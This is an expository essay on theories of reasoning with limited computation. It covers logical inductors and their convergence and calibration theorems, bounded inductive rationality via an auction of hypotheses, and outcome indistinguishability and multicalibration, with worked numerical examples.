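Let $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ be a series of sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time, and let $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ be the price of the $n$-th sentence on day $n$. If all of the sentences are theorems, then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\to 1,$$

even if their proofs take much longer than $n$ days to arrive. For example, suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input. Eventually, the market is nearly certain that the next output will be one of these, long before anyone could run the program to check. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly buy the sentences at too low a price and wait for the proofs.

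This also answers a question from Manfred's post. Many people believe that P does not equal NP because a long search has found no fast algorithm for NP-complete problems. Manfred wondered whether a predictor that learns from such evidence must satisfy Gaifman's condition, which requires belief in a general statement to approach certainty as the statement passes every test. Logical inductors don't satisfy it. If nobody can prove that the slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, the probability they assign to this statement stays below some level less than 1, even though the probability they assign to each new case approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Sawin and Demski that no method can have a computable approximation, satisfy a weak form of consistency, avoid certainty about unprovable statements, and meet Gaifman's condition all at once.

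The result that covers the prime numbers concerns patterns that no trader can predict. Suppose that each sentence has a proof or a refutation, and let $\theta_i$ be 1 if $\phi_i$ is provable and 0 if it is not. A critic gives each sentence a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The weights must have an infinite sum and depend continuously on the prices, and the critic must be able to write down the formulas for them in polynomial time. The series counts as pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if, for every such choice of weights,

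$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}=p.$$

The theorem states that in this case $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\to p$.

Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "The $10^n$-th prime ends in 7." If no critic can pick out values of $n$ for which $\phi_n$ is unusually likely or unlikely to be true, the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ approaches 1/4 as $n$ grows. Another theorem shows that the prices of the four possible endings approach a total of 1.

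On day 100, $\phi_n$ is about the googolth prime, and the theorem does not constrain its price on that day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on a finite number of days never affects whether a market meets the criterion. A logical inductor may therefore be certain on day 100 that the googolth prime ends in 7, or even that it ends in 2, which is impossible for any prime greater than 2.

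Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. Suppose that, in a sequence with one sentence for each day, infinitely many sentences have prices between $a$ and $b$ on their own days. If the share of these sentences that are true converges, its limit lies between $a$ and $b$. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range again and again. The exact theorem gives partial weight to prices near the ends of the range.

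The share of true sentences may fail to settle even when the forecasts are reasonable. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the sentences in each group are all true or all false depending on one unpredictable digit of π. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence. But at the end of a group of a million, that group makes up 90% of all the sentences so far, so at least 90% of them have had the same answer. The forecaster looks badly calibrated although no feasible method could have done better.

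The market can handle observations as well as mathematics. For instance, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some of the sentences could describe pixels in a webcam image. If the axioms place no constraints on a series of bits, the limiting prices of statements about those bits dominate Solomonoff's universal mixture. Putnam's argument doesn't rule this out, because predicting even the first bit from the limiting prices requires an endless computation.

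### The wait for good prices

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's running time as "abysmal". Each day the algorithm considers more traders and searches by brute force for prices that suit all of them. It also can't focus on a question its user cares about. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. With faster traders, the market would run faster but learn fewer patterns.

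No program can calculate how long the prices of theorems take to become accurate. If one could, then given any theorem and any $\varepsilon$, it would output a day after which the theorem's price always stays above $1-\varepsilon$. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for an $\varepsilon$ and a later day on which the price is $1-\varepsilon$ or lower. One of these searches must succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence eventually stays below some level less than 1. But no program can decide which sentences are provable.

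The bound on the traders' gains also guarantees little in practice. If the hundredth trader on the list has a budget of one dollar, it can gain up to $3\times 2^{101}$ dollars, or about $7.6\times10^{30}$. A trader that makes ten cents a day from a fault in the prices would take more than $10^{28}$ years to reach this limit.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a related criticism, that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. This is a serious gap for Manfred's purposes, because the theory explains how a predictor can improve without a perfect model but gives almost no assurance to someone with an hour of computing time.

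### Testing decisions instead of beliefs

Good probabilities don't always determine what to do. In one problem, a program chooses between a guaranteed reward of 1/2 and an option that gives 1 if the program is one that takes the guaranteed reward, and 0 otherwise. A program that knew all the consequences of its own code would know which option it was going to take and would then prefer the other one, which is a contradiction.

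Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what an untaken option would have paid. In each round $t$, their agent chooses an option, states an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward $h_t$. The agent has to meet two requirements. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

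$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

The other concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. If a hypothesis does this infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to follow the hypothesis's recommendation in some set of test rounds $M$, and the total

$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds $T$ in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

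To see how the requirements work together, suppose that in each round t the agent can either take a guaranteed payment of $x_t$ or make a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis always takes the payment and promises $x_t$. It never breaks its promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always bets on the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits look random to the agent, this hypothesis earns about 0.5 on average in its test rounds, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. Similar hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of 1/2 and $x_t$. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, it must also earn that much, which requires betting when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and taking the payment when $x_t$ is above 1/2.

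In the self-referential problem, the agent learns to take the certain reward of 1/2 almost always. By the standard used for expert advice, its regret is 1/2 in every round, because the second option would have given a reward of 1. Any other nonrandom choice does as badly. Choosing at random would fix this if the environment couldn't predict the random choices, but Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring it because minimizing regret can mean accepting lower rewards.

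An auction is enough to build such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account and bids either the reward it predicts or its balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. It then subtracts the bid from the winner's account and adds the actual reward, so hypotheses that keep overestimating run out of money. Every account also receives a small allowance each round, so that even a hypothesis with a bad record gets another chance.

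The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the $i$-th hypothesis receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. The allowances add up to about 24 over a million rounds, so the average overestimate is at most 0.000024. But the tenth hypothesis would need about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds to accumulate enough allowance to outbid a rival that always bids 0.5. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$ reduces this to about 660 rounds, but raises the limit on the average overestimate over a million rounds to 0.0033. The designer can therefore trade accuracy for earlier tests of hypotheses far down the list.

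The auction doesn't require a fixed point, so it takes far less computation than a logical inductor. If each hypothesis takes at most about $g(t)$ steps in round $t$, the agent needs about $g(t)\,q(t)$ steps, where $q$ can grow arbitrarily slowly. Only $g(t)$ steps aren't generally enough. As in Putnam's argument, the learner has to be somewhat more powerful than what it learns.

If a fast program can identify an option that pays at least $L_t$ in each round, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least the average of $L_t$. The same holds for options whose payoffs look random and have a known mean. But the agent pursues only the current round's reward, and its estimates need not obey the rules of probability. The theory also places few limits on behaviour in games. Two such agents may learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can also settle close to any other pattern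 of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone.

Oesterheld and colleagues claim that no theory can explain how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. They instead study an agent that learns over many problems. Their theorems, like those about logical inductors, hold in the limit.

### Forecasts that pass an audit

Separate work in cryptography and fairness research gives guarantees that apply much sooner. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what it means for a program to assign a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years. The patient will either survive or not, and with enough medical detail no two patients are alike, so there may be no group of matching patients among whom to count survivors. The outcomes may not even be random.

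Their answer is to treat the predictor as a machine for simulating outcomes. Pick a person $i$ at random, and let $o_i$ be the person's real outcome, 0 or 1. Let $\tilde o_i$ be a simulated outcome, which is 1 with the probability $p_i$ that the predictor gives. A test $A$ looks at the person and an outcome and prints 0 or 1. The predictor passes if every test in a chosen class satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(i,o_i)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i)=1]\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

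Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell which are which. A forecast of 1/2 for everyone then passes all efficient tests, even though it is wrong about every patient. Dwork and colleagues regard it as the best computationally feasible forecast. A forecast of 1/2 for each bit from a secure pseudorandom generator also passes all efficient tests, even though the generator's seed determines every bit.

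The tests can have different degrees of access to the predictor. A medical board might see only patients and outcomes, or also the forecast for each of those patients. It might be able to request forecasts for other patients, or even read the program's code. If the board sees the forecasts for those patients but has no other access to the program, passing its tests is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which means that the forecasts are calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. If smokers are one of the groups, for example, about 70% of the smokers given a 70% chance of survival must survive.

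### Correcting the forecasts

For tests that see only people and outcomes, a simple algorithm can find a predictor that passes. Let $c(i)$ be the probability that the test prints 1 when person $i$ has outcome 1, minus the probability that it prints 1 when the same person has outcome 0. If $p^*_i$ is the true probability, the difference between the test's results on real and simulated outcomes is

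$$\mathbf{E}\big[c(i)\,(p^*_i-p_i)\big].$$

We don't know $p^*_i$, but we can replace it with the recorded outcome, which has the same average.

The algorithm starts with a forecast of 1/2 for everyone. If some test $c$ finds a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the algorithm adds $\varepsilon\,c(i)$ to each person $i$'s forecast, or subtracts it if the gap is negative. It then raises any forecast below 0 to 0 and lowers any above 1 to 1. It repeats these steps until every test passes.

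To see that the process stops, look at the average squared distance from the true probabilities. For a positive gap, a correction changes it to

$$\mathbf{E}[(p^*_i-p_i)^2]-2\varepsilon\,\mathbf{E}[c(i)(p^*_i-p_i)]+\varepsilon^2\,\mathbf{E}[c(i)^2].$$

The middle term lowers the distance by more than $2\varepsilon^2$ and the last raises it by at most $\varepsilon^2$, so each correction removes more than $\varepsilon^2$. The starting distance is at most 1/4, because no probability is more than 1/2 away from 1/2. There are therefore at most

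$$\frac{1}{4\varepsilon^2}$$

corrections, or 100 if $\varepsilon=0.05$. This holds however many tests there are and however complicated the truth is.

With real data, we have to estimate the gaps from a sample. To allow for measurement errors, we can take smaller steps, correcting the predictions by $\varepsilon/5$ times $c(i)$ whenever a measured gap is at least $3\varepsilon/5$. The process still works if each measurement is within $\varepsilon/5$ of the true gap. For a given predictor, a million tests and $\varepsilon=0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 380,000 independent records are enough to measure every gap that accurately with 99% confidence.

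Suppose we want to forecast an illness for people who are smokers, over 60, both or neither, with a quarter of the population in each category. The tests check the average forecast for smokers, for people over 60 and for everyone. The table starts with a forecast of 0.4 for everyone, which is the correct overall average. In each row, we shift all the forecasts for one group by the group's full average error, if that error times the group's share of the population exceeds 0.05.

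| Correction | Neither | Smoker only | Over 60 only | Both | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Raise smokers by 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| Lower everyone by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Raise over-60s by 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Lower everyone by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| True rates | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

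Because the groups overlap, correcting the forecast for one group can make it worse for another, but each correction reduces the squared error. The process stops after four corrections, compared with a limit of 36 for this starting point. The forecast for people in both groups is still 0.3 too low.

A stricter tolerance improves the forecasts, but they only approach 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which pass all three tests perfectly even though each is still off by 0.1. Multicalibration would detect this error, because smokers with a forecast of 0.8 fall ill 90% of the time. In this example, correcting the forecast for each set of people who received the same one gives the true rates.

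According to *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), any collection of large groups has a multicalibrated predictor that is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. In the version by Dwork and colleagues, each test is a circuit with at most $s$ gates, and a predictor of size proportional to $s/\varepsilon^2$ can pass the tests even if the process that generates the outcomes is far more complicated.

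Tests with more access are harder to pass. If a test can request forecasts for up to $q$ other people, the known construction has size $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. Dwork and colleagues prove that, under plausible assumptions about computational complexity, no construction can keep the size polynomial in both $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$. They conclude from this that courts using such programs should let auditors query them, because past forecasts alone may not reveal faults.

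### Who the critics are

A logical inductor has to withstand every polynomial-time trader, whereas an audit uses only a class of tests that someone has chosen beforehand. That class can be enormous, but the algorithm must still find any test in it that the predictor fails, which would be infeasible with $2^{100}$ unstructured tests.

In return, the audit gives known limits on the number of corrections and records needed. These limits assume that the records come from the same distribution as the people the predictor will be used on. Logical induction needs no such assumption, but its user can't calculate when the prices will become reliable. Dwork and colleagues also consider tests that examine several outcomes at once, which they describe as closer to daily weather forecasting. An investor with a single history of share prices would still need some reason to think that the future will resemble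 the audited period.

An audited predictor can keep a fault forever if nobody tests for it, and the harm depends on who finds it. In the example of patients who are certain to live or die, a forecast of 1/2 passes every efficient test, but someone who knew the hidden rule would win every even-money bet against it. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the forecasts for a group that makes up 1% of the population can also be completely wrong without failing a test. A logical inductor eventually corrects any fault that a polynomial-time trader can exploit at bounded risk, but the hundredth trader on its list may gain $10^{30}$ dollars before then.
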